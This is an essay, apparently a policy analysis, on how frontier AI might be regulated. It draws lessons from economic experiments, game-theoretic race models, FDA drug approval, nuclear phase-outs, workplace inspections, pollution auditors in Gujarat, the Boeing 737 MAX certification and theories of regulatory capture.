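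Developers who train smaller models to escape a law also do less damage than the carmakers in the Japanese case. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which the standard was meant to reduce, but a smaller model may well be less dangerous. The danger comes from developers who reach the same capability with less of whatever the law measures. As training methods improve, this will happen even if nobody is trying to avoid the law, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss more of the models it was meant to catch. Tests of a model's capabilities are harder to escape in this way, but they cost more, and a developer would have to run them before knowing whether the law applied. A size threshold at least spares small companies that expense, which answers part of David Sacks's complaint about startups.

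### Firewood in Colombia

In all these cases, people pursued their own interests both before and after the rule took effect. But some people voluntarily restrain their self-interest, and a rule can make them less willing to do so. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, tested this with 112 villagers in rural Colombia, most of whom had known one another for much of their lives.

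The villagers played in groups of eight, for real money. In each round, every player privately chose how many months, up to eight, to spend gathering firewood. Gathering more wood paid the player more but washed soil into the river and spoiled the water for everyone. If all eight chose one month, each would earn 645 points, the best result for the group. If each player considered only his own earnings, all would choose six months and earn about 155. In the opening rounds, when players could not talk to each other, they chose a little over four months on average, so they were already showing some restraint.

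Nine groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds but could not threaten or pay one another. The other five groups still could not talk, but they now had a rule against gathering for more than one month. Each player had a 1-in-16 chance of being inspected each round, and the fine was 100 points for every month over the limit.

| | Before the change | After it, first three rounds | After it, last three rounds |
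|---|---|---|---|
| Points per round with the rule | 403 | 537 | 366 |
| Months of gathering with the rule | a little over 4 | 2.60 | 4.13 |

The rule worked well at first. In the first round under it, players chose to spend less than two months gathering wood, on average, but they soon learned how little they risked by breaking the rule. By the end they were gathering about as much wood as before and earning less. The groups that could talk cut their gathering time from 4.4 months to 3.5 and kept it there. By the last rounds they were earning about 26 percent more than the groups with the rule.

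Cardenas and colleagues think the rule drove out concern for others. They compared each player's choice with the one that would have earned him the most, given what the rest of his group did. Before the rule, players gathered about 3.5 months less than a selfish player would have. By the end, the gap had shrunk to 1.7 months, and in four of the five groups it had almost disappeared. Those four groups earned 296 points a round, compared with 373 before the rule. The fifth group followed the rule closely and earned 641.

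The result needs to be replicated, because only five groups played under the rule and one of them was so different. Averaged over all the rounds, the rule raised earnings from 377 to 449, so the harm appeared only as the rule's effect wore off. Fines also explain some of the final loss, since a player at 4.13 months could expect to lose about 20 points a round to them, roughly half of the drop from 403 to 366. In the two-firm table, a fine below the threshold also left both firms careless and poorer.

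The fine would have had to be about seven times as large to make obeying the rule the better choice. Under the game's payoff formula, a player whose seven neighbours all obeyed could gain 43 points by gathering for a second month, while the expected fine was just over 6. The researchers kept the fine low on purpose because they thought weak enforcement was typical of the rules villagers faced. The experiment is therefore evidence against weakly enforced rules, but it does not show how a strictly enforced one would have worked.

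Companies may also respond differently from the villagers, who held back partly out of concern for people they knew. A company's restraint may depend more on its reputation and its staff. Still, an AI company that now tests more than the law requires could come to treat a legal minimum as sufficient, especially if it saw rivals go unpunished for ignoring even that minimum. Cardenas and colleagues suggest that governments might avoid the problem by drawing up rules with local organisations, but their experiment did not test this, since none of their groups had both a rule and a chance to talk.

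## When regulation costs more than the harm it prevents

A safety rule can do harm even if everybody obeys it. A speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour on motorways would save lives, but few drivers would think it worth the extra hours of travel. Over-regulation is restriction that does society more harm than it prevents. To avoid it, a legislature needs to know roughly how dangerous an activity is and how much people gain from it, and with a new technology it often knows neither.

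### How much risk a race can justify

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) analyzes when a safety rule would help the competitors in a technology race and when it would only slow them down. In its basic model, two teams race for a large prize. A safe team moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips precautions and moves at a higher speed, s, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything. Teams that finish together split the prize. Teams also earn a little income along the way, and safe teams pay for their precautions, but in a short race these amounts are small compared with the prize.

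Call the prize B and the number of rounds a safe team needs W. The model measures success by the average payoff per round, so a team that finishes 1.5 times as fast also earns its prize 1.5 times as fast. Two safe teams each get B / 2W per round. Two unsafe teams each get (1 − p) × sB / 2W. Safety is better for the teams as a group if the first amount is larger, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

What is best for the group may not be what spreads. The model supposes that teams copy others that are doing better, and in a large population the behaviour that wins is the one that pays more when half the teams are safe and half are not. A safe team earns B / 2W against another safe team and almost nothing against an unsafe one, which gets to the prize first. An unsafe team earns (1 − p) × sB / W against a safe team and half of that against another unsafe team. Comparing the totals, safe development spreads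 only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. The table shows what each team earns at four levels of risk, scaled so that each team earns 5 when both are safe.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 6 | 12 | Unsafe development |
| 50% | 5 | 3.75 | 7.5 | Unsafe development |
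| 70% | 5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | Unsafe development |
| 90% | 5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Safe development |

A rule that made both teams safe would lower each team's payoff by 1 at 20 percent, and it would be unnecessary at 90 percent, where they are safe without it. The rule helps them only in between. At 50 percent, they face a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 percent, they face a stag hunt, but unsafe development still spreads because a safe team loses so much to an unsafe rival.

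A rule helps over a wider range of disaster risks when more teams compete. One unsafe team can beat all the safe ones, so in a race between five teams, safe development spreads without a rule only if the chance of disaster exceeds 94 percent. The lower end of the range in which a rule helps stays at 33 percent.

That lower threshold depends on the model's strong assumption that a prize is worth 50% more if it arrives in two years instead of three. If the prize were worth the same whenever it arrived, two unsafe teams would do worse than two safe ones at any risk above zero.

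The model also counts only what the teams themselves gain and lose. In one version a disaster hurts the rival as well, and the thresholds for a short race stay the same, because a safe team racing an unsafe one had almost nothing left to lose. Harm to outsiders makes a bigger difference. Suppose each failure costs the public h times as much as it costs the team. Adding this harm to the comparison between two safe and two unsafe teams gives a new lower threshold:

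p > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + h).

If h is 9, the lower threshold, above which society should want precautions, falls from a 33 percent chance of disaster to about 3 percent. The upper threshold is still 78 percent, because the teams ignore the harm to others. If customers gain as much from the technology as its developers do, the lower threshold rises to about 6 percent. The 33 percent figure therefore doesn't show how much risk the public should accept.

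In Han and colleagues' model, inspectors can catch unsafe teams and take away their income for that round. This penalty makes no difference in a short race, because one round's income is trivial next to the prize. In a very long race, it can deter even risks that would leave the teams better off. Suppose the teams share an income of 4 per round, precautions cost a safe team 1, and inspectors catch an unsafe team half the time. Safe development then spreads whatever the chance of disaster, even though the teams would earn more by taking risks whenever that chance is below one-third.

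These thresholds depend on the assumption that people notice how large a risk is and respond to it, but the players in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han showed little sign of doing so.

### Punishing every risk, or only broken promises

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe teams can punish unsafe ones, for instance by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. Punishment slows the unsafe team and, to some extent, the team that punishes. If it cuts the unsafe team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the safe team's from 1 to 0.7, the safe team now wins, but it takes more than 140 rounds to finish a race that would have taken it 100 without punishment.

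When the chance of disaster is 50 percent, this threat of punishment raises each team's payoff from 3.75 to 5. When the chance is 20 percent, it lowers the payoff from 6 to 5, because teams that punish risk-taking drive out risk-takers even when the risks are worth taking. The less a team loses by punishing others and the more effective the punishment is, the more useful innovation it suppresses.

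Safe teams could instead reward each other, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. Rewards did not suppress useful risk-taking in the model, but they were usually weaker than punishment where safety was needed. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. They suggest strong penalties for products known to be risky, such as new aircraft and medicines.

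In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a penalty that would work even if the government didn't know the risk. In their scheme, each team may pledge before the race to develop safely. The pledge takes effect only if both teams make it, and the penalty applies only to a team that then breaks it. A team that refuses to pledge may take any risk, and a rival that was willing to pledge then drops its own precautions too.

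In simulations, when risk was low, teams that refused to sign and took risks prevailed. At intermediate risk, teams that signed, kept their word and punished cheats prevailed. At high risk, most teams developed safely without signing anything. The results were similar when an outside institution, rather than the other team, imposed the penalty.

The table shows why the pledge works so well. A team that refuses to sign gets no head start, because its rival becomes unsafe as well, whereas signing can lead to a race in which both teams are safe. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, the unsafe race is worth 6 to each team and the safe race 5, so the teams refuse. At 50 percent, the unsafe race is worth only 3.75 and the safe race is still worth 5, so the teams sign. The pledge also requires a substantial penalty for cheating, since some teams signed and then cheated when punishment was inefficient.

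### Who would sign?

A team signs a safety pledge if a safe race is better for the team itself. If the harm to the public is nine times the harm to the team, society would want precautions at a risk of 3 percent, but the team would have no reason to sign at a risk below 33 percent. Such a pledge can end a race that the competitors themselves regret, but it can't make them take into account the harm they do to everyone else. At best, it does only part of what a mandate or liability would do.

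A voluntary safety agreement also needs nearly everyone to join. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, recommends letting companies opt out without repercussion. But in the model, signers act safely only when they are racing other signers. If a race between five firms worked the same way, a single refusal would release the other four from their promise.

One answer is to pay firms to commit to safety. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) modelled an institution with a fixed budget for encouraging people to make and keep a promise to cooperate. Spending part of the budget on those willing to make the promise could increase cooperation considerably, even though it left less for rewarding those who kept it or punishing those who broke it. If the budget was large enough, rewards worked better than punishments. For AI companies, the reward could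 be government contracts or the conditional computing subsidy that Jensen and colleagues suggested.

A pledge with no penalty is much weaker. In the main example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three laboratories risk a catastrophe that would ruin them all. Each hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early, and each counts only a third of the danger it adds. A month's delay therefore has to remove about 33 times as much danger to be worthwhile for one laboratory acting alone as for all three acting together. If they promised to go at the pace that was best for all three, each would gain by speeding up again. The figure of 33 comes from assumed numbers, but the laboratories would still be tempted to break the promise if those numbers were somewhat off.

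In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by the end of the decade most Americans had an unfavourable opinion of chemical companies. In 1989 the American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt but that carried no penalties. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

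Such a programme may attract the worst performers, because membership makes them look like everyone else. Members can also adopt the rules on paper and change very little. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Between 1988 and 2001, plants whose owners took part in the programme increased their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants whose owners did not. AI companies have made similar promises. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had failed to keep them.

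### Drug approval after thalidomide

Medicines are a good test of over-regulation, because people can die from a dangerous drug or from having to wait for a good one. A West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. The drug caused severe malformations in some 10,000 children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more until the danger became known in late 1961.

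Congress responded in 1962 with amendments that required companies to prove a new drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also ended the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA did not object in time. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old law, so the case was a better argument for careful reviewers than for requiring proof of effectiveness.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what the 1962 US drug amendments had cost patients. The number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen from about 40 to about 16. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between drug sales and new drugs to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments, and concluded that the amendments explained the fall. Patients might still have gained if the missing drugs were mostly useless, but he reasoned that doctors would then have given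 up many of the older drugs after trying them, and he found little sign that they had. He put the net loss to patients at $250 million to $350 million a year, about 6 percent of what they spent on drugs.

His critics had two good objections. The first was that the 1962 law might not have caused the whole fall in new drugs. New drugs had already become rarer before 1962, and they also became rarer in countries that had not changed their laws in the same way. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, the stricter American rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. That is a large effect, but other causes, such as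 the exhaustion of easy discoveries, would still explain much of the decline.

In a comment on Peltzman's paper, McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) raised the other objection, disputing how he had measured the value of the missing drugs. His method relies on doctors to discover which drugs work, but Congress had acted because it doubted that they could. A patient who recovers after taking a pill might have recovered without it, and a doctor who sees a few dozen such patients cannot easily tell whether the pill helped. When the FDA reviewed drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it eventually judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

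A later reform gives better evidence on delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, in return for review deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews brought benefits of $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, patients had lost no more than about 56,000 years of life to these drugs.

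The comparison favours speed by a wide margin, but part of the margin comes from the method. Philipson and colleagues converted money into years of life at about $100,000 a year, rather than counting patients who lived longer, and $7 billion to $11 billion of that money was drug company profit. Without the profit, the gain would be about 70,000 to 200,000 years, and the lower end of that range is not far above the estimate of harm. But the estimate of harm was meant to be an upper limit, at least for drugs that companies withdrew.

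Deadlines may also have made some reviews worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Still, the reform shows that a regulator can become faster without lowering its formal standards. If products are delayed because there are too few reviewers, hiring more shortens the delay and need not reduce the benefits of regulation. A regulator of AI with too few engineers could cause long delays and still miss the dangers.

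### Nuclear power after Fukushima

After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany shut 8 of its 17 reactors within months. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly records from power plants to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. This cost society about €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from burning more coal shortened people's lives. A 2019 working version of the paper put the cost higher, at about $12 billion, and the additional deaths at about 1,100 a year.

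These deaths are calculated from pollution levels, and nobody can identify the people who died. But the calculation would have to be very wrong for the policy to have been worthwhile. If a severe nuclear accident would cost €300 billion, then even at the lower estimate of €3 billion a year, the closures would be worthwhile only if the 8 reactors would otherwise have had such an accident about once a century. By 2011 the world's reactors had operated for a combined total of roughly 14,000 years, with two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, 8 reactors would have one about every 900 years.

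Japan stopped all its reactors over the following years and replaced their output with imported fuel, which raised the price of electricity. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. People used less electricity where it became more expensive, and more of them died in very cold weather. An earlier version of the paper estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with just over a quarter of Japan's population. The evacuation around Fukushima killed about 1,230 people, many of them old or ill, while radiation killed hardly anyone.

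Comparing these death tolls is not enough to decide whether Japan should have kept its reactors running. Closing them could prevent another accident but could not undo the one at Fukushima, so the deaths from cold should be weighed against the chance of another accident in a country with frequent earthquakes. Japan had just learned that its precautions were worse than it had believed, and stopping the reactors long enough to inspect them was easier to defend than leaving most of them idle for years.

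Both governments acted against one danger and made another worse, because people still needed electricity and warmth. Germany could have reduced the harm by closing coal plants first, and Japan by helping poorer households with their heating bills. Drug regulation has a similar problem, since a patient who cannot get a new medicine still has the disease. A rule that delays an AI model should therefore be judged partly by what people would use instead, which might be an older model, a human expert or a less careful company's product.

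### Why regulators fear the visible mistake

The victims of thalidomide could be identified, but a patient who dies because a good drug is still under review usually never hears of the drug, and neither does the family. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could not find any case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count.

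A small calculation shows how this can distort decisions. Suppose a product brings a gain of G if it is safe and causes a harm of H if it is not, and p is the chance that it is not. Approval is worthwhile if

p < G / (G + H).

Now suppose the public blames an official fully for harm but gives only a fraction w of that weight to lost gains. An official who wants to avoid blame approves the product only if

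p < wG / (wG + H).

If a product's possible gain and harm are equal, society should accept up to a 50 percent chance of harm. An official who counts lost gains a quarter as much as visible harm will accept only up to 20 percent and reject every product between 20 and 50 percent. Each rejection looks reasonable on its own, because the product did carry a substantial risk.

The bias does not always favour caution, however. Officials seem to respond to whichever loss people can see and trace to a decision. In 1988 people with AIDS surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon sped up its procedures for deadly diseases. Those patients knew what they were waiting for and could organise. Companies with a product under review can also complain, and they have lobbyists. The people who died from German coal smoke could not organise, because none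 of them knew that the reactor closures were harming them.

Frontier AI could get too little regulation and then too much. Before a catastrophe, companies and customers can see what they lose when regulation delays a product, but nobody can point to the disaster that the delay prevented. After a catastrophe, the victims would be visible and governments would face enormous pressure to act at once. A legislature that drafts its rules before an accident has a better chance of weighing the losses from delay against the harm from accidents.

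### Harm that nobody can undo

Over-regulation is easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. Han and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people cannot predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to control. If a product might do permanent harm, waiting for better evidence before allowing it can be right even when it would probably do more good than harm.

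Suppose a product has a 90 percent chance of being safe and bringing benefits of 100, and a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 800. Releasing it now is worth 90 − 80 = 10 on average, which is better than blocking it outright. A year of testing would reveal whether it is safe, but would reduce the benefits of a safe product to 95. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 on average, because the regulator can block the product if it is dangerous.

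If the regulator can recall a dangerous product early, after it has done only 40 of harm, immediate release becomes slightly better than waiting, with a value of 90 − 4 = 86. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued more generally that people who expect to learn more have an additional reason to avoid choices they cannot take back. That reason is much stronger for open-weight models than for models that a developer can switch off.

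The argument supports waiting only if somebody uses the time to learn. If nobody runs the tests, a year's delay only postpones the same risk. Some dangers may appear only when people use the product, and in that case a small trial would be better than a ban.

The harm done by caution can also be irreversible. A patient who dies while waiting for a drug gains nothing from its later approval. The German government at first ordered only a three-month halt for its oldest reactors, which would have left time to compare the dangers. Parliament made the closures permanent that summer, before anyone could have measured the harm they would cause.

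## Inspection, expertise and capture

In the two-firm table, a fine of 5 keeps both firms careful only if inspectors catch a hasty firm more than one time in five. To catch a firm, somebody has to visit it, recognise that it has skipped a test, and report this truthfully. If v, r and h are the chances of each step, given the ones before it, the chance of catching the firm is

p = v × r × h.

Suppose auditors visit 60 percent of firms, recognise 70 percent of the skipped tests there and report 80 percent of those they recognise. Then p is about 0.34 and the expected fine is about 1.7, so both firms are careful. If the auditors grow friendly with the firms and report only 40 percent, the expected fine drops to 0.84 and both firms become hasty again, even though the law and the number of visits haven't changed. Because p is the product of the three rates, more visits can't help much if the inspectors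 don't understand what they are looking at.

### Random inspections in California

Two problems make it hard to show that inspections prevent accidents. Inspectors often go where an accident has just happened, so the workplaces they visit look more dangerous than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes, which can make an ineffective inspection look effective. Researchers can avoid both problems by studying California, where the workplace safety agency randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006.

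*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces that were not chosen, matched by industry, region and similar size. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

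The researchers used workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that firms must keep by law, because inspections give firms no new reason to record claims differently. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained that inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order firms to fill them, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, after the federal government had fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

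The inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, pay, sales or survival. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for jobs than for sales. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in jobs is -0.5 to +5.8 percent, while the interval for sales is -8.4 to +8.8 percent, so a moderate loss of sales remains possible.

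The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". The inspection agency had picked firms at random, but the researchers did not have its list, so they built their own comparison group. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, so the inspections are still the most likely explanation for the later difference in injuries. The study also does not measure how much safer firms became because they feared an inspection. If some of the comparison firms improved for this reason, inspections prevent more injuries than the study found.

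Levine also concludes that the rules themselves were not both expensive and useless, because enforcing such rules would have raised costs without preventing injuries. This argument covers only the rules that firms obey because of an inspection, and it concerns familiar hazards, which a trained inspector can usually recognise on a walk through the building.

### Auditors in Gujarat

A government with too few inspectors can require firms to hire private auditors. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required this of plants likely to cause heavy pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to take readings. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical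 textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, assigned those plants' auditors by lottery, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, giving the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

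Late in the second year, the researchers sent engineers to check plants under the old system as well. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. The engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'.

Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. The study's figures imply that auditors hid about two in three violations under the old system and about one in seven under the new one, assuming that they never reported a clean plant as a dirty one. The improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once also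 reported more pollution where the plant was not paying them.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. The penalties were already severe, but h, the chance of an honest report, had been too low.

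Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them, and with checks alone, auditors would still compete for business by being lenient. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39 percent of the auditors' particulate readings lay just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers'.

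### Auditing an AI company

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes compulsory outside tests for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. A government agency could run them, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. In September he added that Anthropic would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access its employees have.

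In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who would pay these evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. If the company's backers pay them a matching salary, they depend on people who want the company to succeed. He argues that supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires the banks to admit them and backs them with heavy fines.

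The Gujarat experiment supports Karpf's worry about money, but also suggests that private auditors can do the job if someone other than the company being audited hires them. Developers could pay into a common fund, a regulator could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat some of the tests. Companies have promised auditors under a White House accord, and some bills would require evaluators. How useful they are will depend largely on who chooses and pays them.

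This scheme would be hard to copy for AI. Auditors and engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same standard equipment, but no such instrument exists for the danger of an AI model. Two honest teams may disagree because one is better at finding out what the model can do, and paying auditors to agree could then punish the one who found a real danger. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could plant a known fault in a test model and pay auditors for finding it.

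There are also far fewer AI evaluators than the 42 firms that audited plants in the experiment's first year. A lottery among only three or four would do little to stop evaluators and companies from getting to know each other well.

Amodei wants companies to report safety incidents promptly, but the California injury logs suggest a problem with judging companies by the number they report. A company that starts looking harder for incidents will find more of them, so its count may rise while its safety improves. A regulator that punished companies for high counts would discourage them from looking.

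### What Boeing did not tell its regulator

Amodei's model for an AI regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it in the United States. The choice is reasonable, since deaths per passenger on American commercial flights fell by 95 percent in the 20 years before 2018, according to FAA figures cited in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). But the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people.

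Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new version of Airbus's A320. It fitted larger, more efficient engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes intense pressure to cut costs and keep to the schedule. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the planned testing of the aircraft's electronics.

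The new engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, so if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down during normal flight.

The FAA lets selected Boeing employees check parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf. In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed. According to AIN (2020), an aviation news service, the FAA therefore did not examine MCAS in detail and concentrated on features it considered riskier, such as the larger engines.

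In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Four of the authorised employees knew about the test, but the House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The law did not require Boeing to share the result.

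In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a change that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps, but the officials who approved the new manual did not know about the redesign. According to a Courthouse News report on a review by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, Boeing had told FAA staff who took part in flight tests about the change, but not the engineers responsible for certification.

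On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

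### Captured, or badly informed?

The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames "regulatory capture". It cites cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including one about lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general gave a more technical account in a 2021 audit, which found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance did not properly address new technology in old designs. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors also concluded that the system did not give the authorised employees enough independence.

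Officials overlooked the danger of MCAS more from ignorance than from favouritism, because they did not know that the system had become more powerful. But they were ignorant partly because they depended on Boeing's employees to tell them what mattered, and Boeing was in a hurry.

A regulator need not do all the checking itself. Canada and Europe also delegate some certification work, and an agency without industry's specialists could fall years behind. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes an international panel of aviation authorities, which concluded that with enough involvement by the FAA, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". The FAA was not involved enough in certifying the Boeing 737 Max. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports the panel's view that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it properly.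 The Senate report notes that the FAA's Boeing office had only 25 engineers and technical managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing engineers.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each authorised employee itself and to assign them safety advisers from its own staff. The FAA may no longer delegate work on critical safety features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers. It ordered a review of whether the FAA had enough engineers, but a year later the FAA had missed the deadline.

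A Senate Commerce Committee inquiry found that after the crashes, during the work to get the aircraft flying again, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

A law on frontier AI could fail in similar ways. If new models need a full review and updates do not, developers will have a reason to call their next model an update. If developers have to submit only the results that support approval, they can withhold alarming ones. The threat of a huge loss does little to deter an optimistic developer, and it did not prevent the crashes and grounding that cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

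### Stigler's theory

The Boeing case shows how an agency can gradually come to side with a company it oversees. In 1971 the economist George Stigler made the stronger claim that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. The state can help a firm in ways the firm cannot manage alone, by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitutes and fixing prices.

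Suppose a rule adds $5 a year to the bills of 10 million customers and earns three firms an extra $12 million each. Customers lose $50 million and the firms gain $36 million, so society is worse off. But each firm would spend up to $12 million to get the rule, while most customers will never hear of it and hardly any would give up an afternoon to save $5.

One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. The pattern suggests that organised interests influenced the limits, even if officials said the limits were meant to protect the roads.

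The theory explains a good deal, but industries do not always win. In 1978 Congress abolished its controls on air fares and routes, although most large airlines wanted to keep them. The risk of capture depends on which groups organise and who is paying attention.

### The charge against AI companies

Eric Miller, a technology adviser, applies the theory to Anthropic in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). Like David Sacks, he argues that large companies could afford such rules but a ten-person start-up could not. He adds that restrictions on open-weight models would push their users towards paid services such as Anthropic's. He compares this to makers of new medicines designing an approval process too expensive for any generic drug to get through.

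Karpf's version is less hostile. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which would mostly have to continue the testing and auditing it already does, while its rivals would have to catch up.

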